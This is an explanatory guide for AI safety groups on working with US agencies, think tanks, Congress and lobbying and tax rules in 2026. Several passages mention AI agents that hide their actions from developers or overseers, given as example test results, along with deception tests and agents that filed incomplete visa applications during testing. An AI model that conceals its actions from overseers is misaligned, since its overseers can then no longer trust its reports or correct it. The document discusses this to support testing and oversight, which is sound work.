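NIST offers outsiders more ways to do technical work than any other agency involved with frontier AI. Nonprofits can work with its testing centre, which ExecutiveGov describes as industry's main point of contact in government. In March 2026 the centre partnered with the nonprofit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

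The two used a cooperative research and development agreement. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay its partner, so a small nonprofit would need its own money for the project. But it would work alongside the people who run the government's tests, which is worth much more than an hour's meeting with them.

A good evaluation method developed this way could spread beyond the centre and influence what agencies buy. According to NIST, the centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluations when the government buys AI for USAi, its shared platform for federal staff. NIST also drew on what practitioners said at several workshops, and on a literature review, for a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

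The NIST AI consortium is open to more organisations. NIST set it up in 2024 as the AI Safety Consortium and renamed it this year. It has six task groups, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. They cover testing and evaluation, the measurement science behind it, AI's risks and effects, the biases and limits of generative tools, the "cards" that document AI systems, and chemical and biological security.

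An organisation applies by telling NIST that it is interested and what technical capabilities it can offer. NIST said it would choose members on a first-come, first-served basis. Existing members didn't have to reapply, but NIST planned to ask them to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

No task group is specifically about losing control of AI. A group with tests for deception would fit best under testing and evaluation, and one that studies dangerous pathogens would have an obvious task group to join. It is unclear whether membership is worth the effort. The consortium grew from about 200 to about 280 members, yet FedScoop found no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. Before assigning anyone to it, an organisation should ask a current member how often the relevant task group meets and what it has produced.

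NIST's AI Technology Evaluation looks more promising for somebody who already has a test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST announced the programme in July. Researchers can contribute an original dataset with tasks. NIST then runs leading models on it and gives the researchers comparative results, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers can submit models too, but NIST keeps the datasets out of their training data. This solves a common problem with public benchmarks, where a model may score well because it was trained on the questions.

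The researcher with the deception test could try this without first persuading CAISI's director that deception falls within the centre's mandate. It might not work, though, because NIST is introducing the programme in four phases, with limits on what it accepts in the first, and grades performance in selected areas. A set of questions with right answers fits that format better than a test in which an agent works for hours and may hide what it did.

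### Getting a hearing from the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has promised twice that the Super Intelligence Force will talk to people outside the AI industry. Trump's announcement on 4 October mentioned public interest groups, according to MeriTalk. The White House's account of the first meeting, quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, used narrower wording, promising engagement with "consumer protection groups and civil liberties advocates". An AI safety group can reasonably call itself a public interest group, but it would find it harder to justify calling itself a consumer protection or civil liberties group.

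News coverage up to early December describes no meeting between the force and any public interest group, though there may have been private ones. Reuters reported that on 3 December members of the force met the companies that signed the accord. The force's report is due on 12 February, so a group that waits for an invitation will probably miss its chance.

A group should write to the vice chair whose committee covers its subject. Questions about effects on jobs go to the Department of Labor instead, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

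The task force seems readiest to hear from outsiders about incident reporting. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, explained why it is considering mandatory reports by citing Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during testing, between May and August. A memo to Emil Michael, who leads on incident reporting, could propose one sentence for the report recommending that any legal duty to report cover accidents during tests as well as after release. Clayton's example would be the best argument for this because it happened during testing.

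The letter should ask for a meeting and quote the White House's promise to hold such meetings. If nobody replies, the group can give the letter to a member of Congress, who can ask the force which public interest groups it has met.

### The Federation of American Scientists' memo

The Federation of American Scientists published Mingyan (Iris) Liu's memo on Order 14409 on 9 October 2026, a little over four months after Trump signed the order. Liu makes two requests.

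| | Independent assessors | Criteria for trusted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Who would act | The Pentagon | NIST, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA |
| What it would do | Appoint federally funded research centres to assess frontier AI evaluations | Publish criteria based on what an organisation does |
| Problem it addresses | The NSA director sets the standard and also applies it | Nobody outside can tell who qualifies for early access |
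| Basis for acting | The Pentagon already has contracts with the centres | NIST already has a consulting role under the order |

The request to the Pentagon is the stronger of the two. Liu names four research centres that could do the work, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of AI developers. Liu answers the objection about cost by pointing to their existing contracts and staff.

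There is also a precedent in FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. An outside assessor examines a product, and officials make the final decision. Liu proposes the same division of work, so an official who dislikes the idea can't object that it would hand a classified decision to outsiders.

The legal argument is plausible too. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the order allows its director to consult other Pentagon representatives before deciding on a model. The order doesn't require an outside assessor, but the Pentagon could probably use one without asking Trump to amend the order.

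The request to NIST has a weaker basis. Under the order, NIST advises on the benchmark, while the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. NIST could publish criteria as voluntary guidance, but the people choosing the partners could ignore them. The White House would have to tell them to follow the criteria, so the memo needed to ask the White House as well.

The memo has other problems. In one place the assessors would check the government's evaluation standards, and in another they would apparently assess the models themselves, which is a different job with different costs. The centres are independent of AI companies but much less independent of the Pentagon, which pays them. Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies that run the benchmarking as an advantage, though Liu's main complaint is that nobody outside those agencies can catch a mistake. The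 summary also calls NIST the "National Institute of Science and Technology" instead of the "National Institute of Standards and Technology", a trivial slip that people at NIST will notice.

Timing may have mattered more than any of this. The administration finished its framework in early August, so by October the agencies would have had to reopen a process they had just completed. A memo in June could have influenced the first version. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this memo influenced a later version, because the framework is secret.

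In a meeting at the Pentagon, it would be better to drop the NIST request and ask for a trial in which one research centre repeats the NSA's assessment of one model and reports where the results differ. An official could agree to that in a single meeting, and any differences would make the case for permanent assessors much stronger.

An earlier memo, Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), had a similar problem with its audience. It offered a roadmap for making AI models used in national security more reliable and governable. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tied its proposals to the administration's AI Action Plan, which gives an appointee a reason to keep reading. But the memo addressed the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, NIST and the testing centre together, so each could decide that the difficult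 parts were another's responsibility.

### Whether comments change decisions

The largest recent test of public comments on AI policy provides little evidence of their influence. In February 2025 the White House asked for public comments on what its AI Action Plan should include, and it published the plan that July. It received more than 10,000 comments, according to a White House count cited in a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). With so many comments, almost any recommendation in the plan would have matched a request in at least one of them.

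To measure how much comments influenced a rule, a researcher would normally compare the proposed text with the final one and check which commenters' requests match the changes. This method doesn't work for the Action Plan, which had no public draft. Even when there are two texts, a match is weak evidence of influence. Officials may have already planned the change or heard the same advice from a senator, and a well-connected group may ask for things it knows the agency is about to grant. The comparison also misses cases where an early comment persuades an agency not to propose something.

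The Federation of American Scientists sent the White House a comment that combined its staff's ideas with suggestions from scientists and technologists. It later assessed the finished plan in *What’s Progress and What’s Not in the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, a title that suggests it got some of what it wanted. A group in that position can fairly say which of its ideas appear in the plan, but not that its comment put them there, and donors should be suspicious of any group that claims it did.

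NIST said it changed its AI consortium in response to one of the plan's recommendations. Commerce also renegotiated its testing agreements with AI companies to support the plan, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). A sentence in a plan like this can direct an agency's work for more than a year, so a comment is worth writing even if it has only a small chance of changing one.

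There is better evidence of influence on Order 14409, which never had a public comment period. Trump scrapped an earlier version following industry pushback and signed the final one two weeks later, according to CIO Dive. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model, while the signed order allows up to 30. The limit fell after the industry objected, but officials were also arguing among themselves, so the companies may not deserve all the credit. Still, the companies evidently knew enough about the draft to object in time, while most other people had no access to it.

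A group with limited time should still answer a relevant RFI. Answering takes little work and puts the evidence on record, and the group can reuse the text, as Orpheus did when it took its draft response to NTIA to congressional offices. But the group shouldn't rely on a comment alone. It also needs to know the people who write the agency's next draft.

### Secrecy, turnover and "super intelligence"

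#### Criteria and drafts that outsiders can't see

It is hard to criticise a threshold without knowing where it is. De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House has said it will keep the framework under Order 14409 secret, and that the government has not published how it chose the organisations approved for access to models. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where some combination of published criteria, public comments and reviewable records lets outsiders check the government's work.

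De Mooy doesn't argue for publishing everything. For decades, export rules have set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do something similar for AI by publishing the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review and keeping the tests that follow secret.

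This is a good request for an outside group to make because no one needs a security clearance to work on it. But a developer could design a model to stay just below a published threshold, and a threshold based on computing power could miss a small model that is unusually good at hacking. Officials would have to update the threshold often.

Congressional staff sometimes show a trusted group an unpublished bill, but agency officials have less freedom to share their drafts. Visitors can still ask which problem the drafters are finding hardest and offer a paragraph that solves it, which will be useful whatever the rest of the draft says.

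#### Officials who leave

CAISSI has had three leaders since April, and the national cyber director who helped carry out Order 14409 has also left. A group that relies on one sympathetic official can suddenly lose a year's work when that official leaves. It should get to know career staff as well as appointees, send its memo to the office as well as the official, and write the memo so that a successor who has never heard of the group can understand it. Congressional staff leave often too, but the member usually stays, and the group can tell a new aide what the member has already agreed to. A new agency head, by contrast, may have been appointed to do things differently.

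#### Executive Order 14434

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to its text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. They don't have to change laws or revise old regulations, contracts or grants.

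People who write to the government have no such duty. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, finds that the order places no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties. A comment that uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout is lawful.

There is still some reason for caution. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", and it isn't clear what that means for a letter that uses them. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers people who say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he named no consequence. Arnold & Porter advise companies to think carefully about their wording in filings and answers to agencies, and suggest companies may still want to use the old terms when citing existing laws or contracts.

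The simplest solution is to write "super intelligence (artificial intelligence)" once near the top and then use "SI", except when quoting a law. This takes the writer no extra effort and spares the official an awkward decision about whether to pass the memo on. Searches for open dockets need to cover both terms, since older documents still use the old one.

The order also creates a problem for AI safety groups, which have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. Under the order, "super intelligence" covers everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, including ordinary software. An agency could now read a memo warning about "the risks of superintelligence" as a complaint about chatbots. Describing the capabilities is safer, for example "systems that can outperform human experts at almost every task".

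The part of the order that could matter most gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump draft legislation defining "super intelligence". The draft must address whether this definition should change or replace the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The order doesn't specify whether the public will see the draft, and only Congress can enact it. If Congress did, a broader or narrower definition could change which systems existing AI laws cover. Groups that care about those laws should ask committee staff whether the White House has sent them anything.

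## Working with think tanks

Agency officials and congressional staff rely on think tanks for work they don't have time to do themselves, such as comparing ways to test a model or estimating the cost of a new office. A think tank may already have a meeting with a senior official whom an AI safety researcher can't get a meeting with. It can also publish the researcher's results or invite the researcher to brief decision-makers.

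### Kinds of think tank

| Kind | Examples | How it works | Who tends to listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract research | RAND, MITRE, Institute for Defense Analyses | Agencies pay for studies and usually set the questions | The agencies that pay |
| University centre | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI | Academics and analysts publish research and data | Committee staff and agency experts |
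| National security institute | Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Stimson Center | Analysts and former officials study defence and foreign policy | The Pentagon, the State Department and defence committees |
| Party-aligned or ideological | Heritage, American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Cato and Foundation for American Innovation on the right; Center for American Progress on the left | Staff develop proposals that suit a party or a set of principles | Allied politicians and their appointees |
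| Specialist | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Institute for Progress, Federation of American Scientists | Small teams write detailed proposals on AI or science | Officials and staff who already work on AI |

The categories overlap, and private donors pay for much of the work outside the first row. Critics dispute how much donors and think tank staff who move into government influence policy.

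**Contract research** is the hardest kind for an outsider to influence, because the client usually chooses the question. Some of it happens in federally funded research centres, which are private organisations that work closely with one agency for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* cites a panel of experts who thought the best agencies set such a centre's objectives and let it decide how to meet them. A researcher with a new test should therefore approach the centre's technical staff, who may be able to choose methods even when they can't choose subjects. RAND also publishes AI work for a wider audience. In 2024 it set out five security levels AI companies could use to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

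**University centres** give their staff more freedom to pick subjects. CSET's Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified on AI oversight to a Senate subcommittee in 2024.

**National security institutes** treat AI mainly as a matter of defence and rivalry with China. CNAS has worked on security features built into AI chips. David Bray of the Stimson Center argued at a House hearing in September 2025 that federal law should override state AI laws.

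**Party-aligned think tanks** act as extra staff for politicians who share their views. Political scientist E. J. Fagan, who wrote a book about them called *The Thinkers*, explains the model in an interview, *How think tanks drive polarization and policy* (Grossmann, 2024). Heritage wrote a plan for every federal agency before the 1980 election, and Ronald Reagan gave it to his department heads, some of whom had written chapters of it. Project 2025 repeated the exercise on a larger scale. AEI is closer to a university, with scholars who publish when their research is finished.

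**Specialist groups** produce the most detailed proposals on frontier AI. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress published 23 recommendations on how the government should prepare for AI that automates AI research. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* sets out what the executive branch should do over six months to prepare for sudden jumps in AI capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a new federally funded AI laboratory for the Commerce Department. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, it also proposed a much larger version of the government's testing centre, with its own high-security computing facilities.

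#### Sceptics of AI regulation

Some of the most active think tanks on AI oppose much of what AI safety groups want. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute testified at three AI hearings in the first half of 2025, according to the institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). At one of them, in May, Thierer and a US Chamber of Commerce witness were due to warn that American copies of the European Union's AI Act could throttle innovation, according to *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*.

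Thierer testified again in September. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) reports that he gave a House subcommittee several options for overriding state AI laws, from a general moratorium to a narrower measure covering only subjects such as frontier models. The testimony was useful, whatever one thinks of its aim, because members who found a moratorium too drastic could still consider a narrower option.

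Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, doubts the most extreme risks. At the closed session described by Rep. Min's office, Rep. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Atkinson replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." Safety researchers should expect someone like Atkinson to be in the room and to have already met the members.

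A test result is worth showing to sceptics before publication. They will find its weak points eventually, and Republican offices may ask them about it anyway. A sceptic who opposes licensing might still accept that a particular model hid its actions from its developer.

### How a paper becomes advice

#### Choosing the question

A good question for a think tank is one that an official will soon have to answer. Fagan told Grossmann that AEI published a book against subsidies for supersonic passenger jets about a week after Congress voted on the subsidies. Two congressional staffers complained, and AEI's president replied that the book wasn't meant to influence the vote. The staffers helped found Heritage in 1973, partly so that research would arrive in time for votes.

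AI think tanks can now work quickly. OpenAI published its blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. The Institute for Security and Technology had a provision-by-provision analysis ready for Congress by 18 June. In July, more than 1,300 AI company employees signed a letter asking the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, and the Institute for Progress responded in about a month. The institute found good evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but much less certainty about how far that would speed up AI or what risks it would bring.

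Of the four party-aligned think tanks in Fagan's book, only Heritage wrote more about a subject when Congress took it up. The others mostly kept to the subjects their experts already covered. A safety researcher should look at what a think tank's staff have written over the past year, since they probably won't change direction for an outsider.

#### Review

Before publishing, authors usually send a draft to people who might find mistakes or object later. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system for dangerous AI capabilities, thanks 27 named people for their feedback, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation. It also thanks unnamed staff of governments and AI companies.

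Such a wide review improves a paper and introduces it to people who may be asked about it. According to the acknowledgements, taking part does not necessarily imply endorsement, so a staffer who sees Hammond's name there shouldn't assume that conservatives support the proposal.

#### Briefings and publicity

*The US AI policy landscape* notes that the most effective think tanks get to know staff and officials so that they can put research in front of the right person at the right moment, rather than publishing 50-page reports and hoping someone reads them.

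Publicity can help too. The Institute for Progress's work on automated AI research also appeared as two guest posts on the economics blog Noahpinion. The first assessed the employees' letter, and the second, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gave the recommendations. The blog reaches people who don't read think tank reports, but someone still had to take the recommendations to the officials who could carry them out.

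#### Testimony

Think tanks supply a small share of the witnesses at congressional hearings. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, classified the affiliations of witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018. Think tanks and universities together provided 8.45% of the witnesses. Federal officials made up about 25%, and representatives of corporations and trade associations about 15%.

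Committees invited think tanks and universities more often when a hearing wasn't about a specific bill. When a hearing was about a bill, they turned more to trade associations, unions and membership groups, which could show who supported it. A researcher who wants a think tank colleague to testify should therefore suggest it while the committee is still exploring the subject.

Ban and colleagues also found that when the president's party didn't control Congress, committees invited relatively fewer federal officials and more people from think tanks and universities. That will be the case from January 2027. If the pattern holds, committees will want more outside experts on AI while the government's testing centre is publishing very little.

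The best count of AI witnesses covers only six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) lists 21 witnesses, of whom only Toner came from a think tank. Several others were academics, such as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Leach's text counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, which doesn't match the list of 21, so the list is the better guide. One subcommittee chose all these witnesses. Other committees can choose very differently, as the R Street Institute's repeated appearances in 2025 show.

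Leach also found that senators repeated industry's claims about AI's benefits without the caveats. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet help cure cancer. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach chose the examples, and Blumenthal may have got the idea elsewhere. Even so, witnesses should put an important caveat in the same short sentence as the finding. For example, "The model hid its actions in 6 of 50 simulated tests" is harder to misquote than "AI hides its actions" followed by a paragraph on methods.

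#### The memo in the drawer

Fagan's best example of a memo that arrived when officials needed it comes from the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The Senate had passed a version that Democrats considered unfinished. Democrats then lost a special election in Massachusetts, which left them without the 60 votes they needed to pass a better version. Some in the White House wanted to settle for a much smaller bill.

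Staff at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a progressive think tank, saw that Democrats could instead finish the law through budget reconciliation, which doesn't require 60 votes in the Senate. Several of the staff had recently worked for Congress's budget and research offices. They wrote a memo with 13 steps for doing this and gave it to someone in the White House. According to Fagan, the memo convinced President Obama, and Democrats used the procedure.

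The memo's readers already wanted health reform, so the memo didn't need to persuade them it was a good idea. They had run out of ways to pass the law.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force is a similar but less certain opportunity for AI safety groups. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force's recommendations on responding to AI breaches and jailbreaks will include ways to use powers the government already has. Anyone who worked on the 2024 early warning proposal could cut it to two pages, identify the steps that need no new law, and send it well before the force reports in February.

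### How an AI safety researcher can take part

A request to a think tank should help its staff with something they are already writing. A congressional office needs an action its member can take, and an agency needs a reason to think its mandate covers the request. A think tank's analysts can write about almost anything, but they will want to reach their own conclusions. Offering to check a draft's section on model evaluations is therefore likely to go better than asking them to endorse a pause in AI development.

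#### Reviewing drafts

Offering to review drafts is the easiest way to start. The researcher can write to an analyst whose earlier work was good, mention one thing it got right and one it missed, and offer to read the next draft. Comments are most useful when they include a replacement sentence. If a draft claims that evaluations can prove a model safe, the researcher might suggest: "Evaluations can reveal dangerous behaviour, but passing them doesn't show that a model is safe."

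A reviewer who disagrees with a paper's recommendations can still correct factual errors. Some employers don't allow staff to be named in acknowledgements, so it is sensible to ask before reviewing whether the paper will list its reviewers.

#### Joint papers

A joint paper makes sense when neither the safety researcher nor the think tank could write it alone. The researcher may know how to detect deception in an AI agent, and the think tank's policy analyst may know which agency could require the test and what that would cost. They should agree in advance on who has the final say on the recommendations and what they will do if the results are disappointing. A think tank that publishes only the alarming findings will damage the researcher's reputation as well as its own.

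The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for an AI laboratory shows what policy analysts can add. It ties the laboratory to the administration's AI Action Plan. According to the proposal, nearly two fifths of the plan's recommendations involve the Commerce Department. It offers a small version for a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and for the full version it points to an existing centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. It also acknowledges that recent centres took about 18 months to establish. Officials can use these details, which most technical papers leave out, to judge whether the idea is realistic.

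#### Workshops

Workshops are a good place to meet possible co-authors. Keynote speakers at the Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference have included Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, Toner, and Representative Bill Foster, who spoke about his bill on verifying where advanced chips are. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) describes a programme of more than 20 speakers from government, universities and industry. A researcher will probably get more from arranging two conversations beforehand than from trying to speak to Foster after his speech.

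#### Supplying test results

Original results are the most valuable thing a safety researcher can offer a think tank, because few think tanks can run their own tests on frontier models. The researcher should send the results with the model's version, the number of runs, the code and an account of what the test can't show. If an AI agent hid its actions in 6 of 50 runs, for example, a policy analyst also needs to know whether the instructions gave it an incentive to deceive. The researcher should leave out dangerous details, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

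Think tanks can use such results in comments on proposed rules as well as in their own reports. The Institute for Progress' *Emerging Technology* page, for example, lists its comments on a proposed rule about federal funding. A group already writing a comment on AI testing may welcome a paragraph with data, especially when the deadline is close.

### What research shows about influence

Most large studies of think tanks count citations, which show whose work people in government use in their documents but not whose work changed a decision.

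*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) examines about two million policy documents from more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies, and traces which other policy documents the government bodies cited. Cited documents that drew on scientific research came from think tanks more often than from other government bodies, while those that cited no research usually came from government. The test for drawing on research was very lenient, since one reference to a scientific paper was enough. Still, the study suggests that think tanks are a major route by which science reaches government.

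House and Senate committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats were in control and right-leaning ones more when Republicans were. *Partisan Policy Networks* (Albert, 2025) describes many research organisations as party allies that share goals and trust with politicians, and argues that the resulting policy is often poorly informed. A safety group that works only with left-leaning think tanks may therefore gain readers in the new Congress but lose them when control changes.

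The left and right also use different evidence. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) covers 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

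Even when left- and right-leaning think tanks both cited science, they rarely cited the same papers. Among papers that think tanks cited at least twice, 20.5% had citations from both sides. If politics made no difference, the share would have been about 50.6%. Two think tanks' reports on the minimum wage cited 62 papers between them and had one in common.

The researchers tested whether the gap between the parties arose because they were working on different subjects, and found that this explained only part of it. But they left out centrist and nonpartisan think tanks, so the results don't describe the whole field. Alexander Furnas, one of the researchers, said in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025) that think tanks have "an extremely profound influence" in the US, though counting citations can't establish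 whether that is true.

Distrust is one likely reason for the gap. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, 96.0% of Democrats trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans. In *White Paper Trail*, a critical review of Fagan's book, Troy argues that many scholars went to think tanks because universities had become hostile to conservatives. A safety researcher visiting a conservative think tank should rely less on academic credentials and let its staff check the data themselves.

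#### Reaching both parties

Kim and colleagues found that ideological think tanks cited their allies less, and non-ideological bodies such as RAND more, in policy documents that drew on science. They didn't necessarily cite their opponents more. Both parties may therefore be more likely to accept a test result that RAND has checked than one from an advocacy group, although the study shows only a correlation.

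Think tank documents also seem to be cited more when they draw on evidence that both parties use. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) compared think tank documents that cited such evidence with ones that cited only one side's. After allowing for differences such as topic, year and think tank, they found that the documents citing bipartisan evidence received 36.9% more citations in later policy documents. For right-leaning think tanks, the advantage was 65.0%.

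Two of their findings are discouraging for AI. In computer science, the share of papers that both parties cited was 20% to 25% of what chance would predict. These papers also tended to be older, whereas a test of a frontier model can be out of date within months. AI safety researchers may do better to seek agreement on a testing method, because it can remain useful after the models it tests are replaced.

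#### Whether think tanks make an issue partisan

Fagan found that the four party-aligned think tanks testified more often shortly before Congress became more polarised. The two trends matched too closely for Fagan to accept a simple causal explanation, which would make think tanks the only cause of polarisation. Polarisation probably also increases think tank testimony, since Fagan reports in *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* that committees call more think tank witnesses as an issue becomes more polarised.

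Science and technology was one of the areas these four think tanks mostly ignored, and it wasn't very polarised. They now give AI much more attention. Safety groups need allies who can reach each party, but if one party's think tanks adopt AI safety as their cause, the other party's may start opposing it. Giving the same results to think tanks on both sides at the same time would reduce this risk but not remove it.

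### Whether it matters that most proposals fail

Andrew Selee believes that most think tanks would usually fail if judged by whether their policies were adopted, which is a serious objection to spending money on them. The usual reply is that a few large successes justify the total spending.

One adopted proposal can justify the cost of many that fail. Suppose a think tank spends $100,000 on each of 50 proposals and the government adopts one. That success cost $5 million, which is very little if it prevents a catastrophe but a waste if the government would have done the same thing anyway. The citation studies don't report an adoption rate, and even a reliable rate wouldn't show whether the government would have acted without the think tank.

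The famous successes are weaker evidence than they look. People remember the reconciliation memo because the law passed, and nobody collects the memos that were ignored. Democrats might also have found the procedure without help, since it already existed and their own budget staff knew about it.

The same law shows why the number of adopted proposals can be a misleading measure of a think tank's success. In the late 1980s, Heritage developed the requirement that everyone buy health insurance as a conservative alternative to a government system. About twenty years later, the requirement became a central part of Obama's law, which Heritage opposed.

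A safety group could have a similar experience if it proposed government testing of frontier models as a first step towards stopping dangerous ones, and companies then used the tests to argue that no further rules were needed. Before publishing, the group should decide whether it would still want the proposal if none of its other proposals were adopted.

The reply to Selee's objection works best for think tanks that know a procedure or technical subject well and can respond quickly when someone needs them. It is much less convincing as a defence of publishing dozens of proposals that nobody requested. A think tank waiting for its one big success can look exactly like one that will never succeed, so funders need earlier signs to tell them apart.

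#### What would count as success

Downloads and press mentions are poor signs of a think tank's influence. Fagan points out that videos from some very important think tanks get only about a thousand views, because their real audience is a small number of policymakers.

For a safety researcher, the first good sign is a change to the think tank's draft. If the published version corrects a claim about what evaluations can prove, the researcher has improved something that officials may read. An even better sign is the analyst returning with a question about a different paper, because that suggests the analyst found the help useful.

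Requests from government are stronger evidence of a think tank's influence than publications are. An official who asks for a two-page version of a paper by Friday probably has a decision to make. Without naming anyone, a think tank can record the date of each request, the kind of office that made it, what the office wanted and what happened next. After a year, this record would be more useful to funders than a list of publications.

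Another good sign is when an unlikely ally uses a safety group's work. If R Street cites the group's test results while opposing its bill, R Street found the results convincing despite having no reason to favor the group.

The best evidence that a think tank influenced a decision is that the decision changed after its advice arrived and an official can explain why. The think tank should keep its dated memo and ask the official what would have happened without the advice. Officials may be too polite to say that the decision would have been the same, so it helps to ask who else had suggested the idea. If several others had, the think tank should claim only a share of the credit.

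## Lobbying, tax and disclosure rules

Suppose an AI safety charity asks the president's science adviser to have CAISI publish its tests of American models. Under tax law the charity isn't lobbying, because CAISI could publish the tests without a new law. But under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which makes organisations register and report if they lobby enough, the same conversation is a lobbying contact, because the Act also covers talks with senior executive branch officials about government policy.

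The reverse can happen too. If the charity volunteers to testify against a bill, the testimony is lobbying under tax law, but the Disclosure Act exempts testimony to congressional committees. A group has to check each activity against both laws.

This section describes the law as of December 2026 and is not legal advice. A group close to any of these limits should ask a lawyer who works with nonprofits.

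### What tax law counts

Many think tanks and advocacy groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which means donors can deduct their gifts but the groups may do only a limited amount of lobbying. The tax regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) defines direct lobbying as a communication with a legislator or legislative employee that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A think tank can tell a staffer that AI agents sometimes deceive their developers without lobbying, but it is lobbying if it adds that Congress should therefore pass the FRONTIER Act.

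Specific legislation includes proposals that nobody has introduced yet, so a charity is lobbying if it gives a staffer draft bill text that it supports. Senate confirmations also count as legislation, such as the vote on the nominee to lead CISA. A treaty counts once the president's representative starts negotiating it with other countries, so arguments a charity has made for years in favor of an AI treaty could become lobbying at that point.

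Agencies aren't legislative bodies, so a charity can ask one for a rule, a new test or an investigation without using any of its lobbying allowance. It can even ask a member of Congress to write to an agency about proposed regulations, which the lobbying regulation lists as an example of something that isn't direct lobbying.

The exception is a communication with an executive branch official who may help to write legislation, if the main purpose is to influence that legislation. A memo asking members of the Super Intelligence Force to use powers they already have does not count toward the tax limit, but one asking them to recommend that Congress make incident reports mandatory could well count. So could a proposed budget that a charity writes for CAISSI to submit to Congress.

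Grassroots lobbying means trying to influence legislation through the public. The communication must refer to specific legislation, take a view on it, and encourage people to act, for example by giving them a legislator's phone number or naming undecided committee members. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity sends out coupons reading "I support a drug-free America" for people to post to their legislators. This isn't lobbying because the slogan doesn't refer to a specific bill. "I support safe AI" would probably be fine for the same reason. "Ban superintelligence" is riskier, since Sanders and Casar have written a bill to do that.

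### A budget for a $2 million charity

A charity can choose between two ways of measuring its lobbying. By default it faces a vague test of whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of its activities. The alternative is the expenditure test, which sets a limit in dollars. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale, which depends on the charity's "exempt purpose expenditures", roughly what it spends on its charitable work, leaving out some fundraising costs. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the sum is:

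| Part of yearly spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

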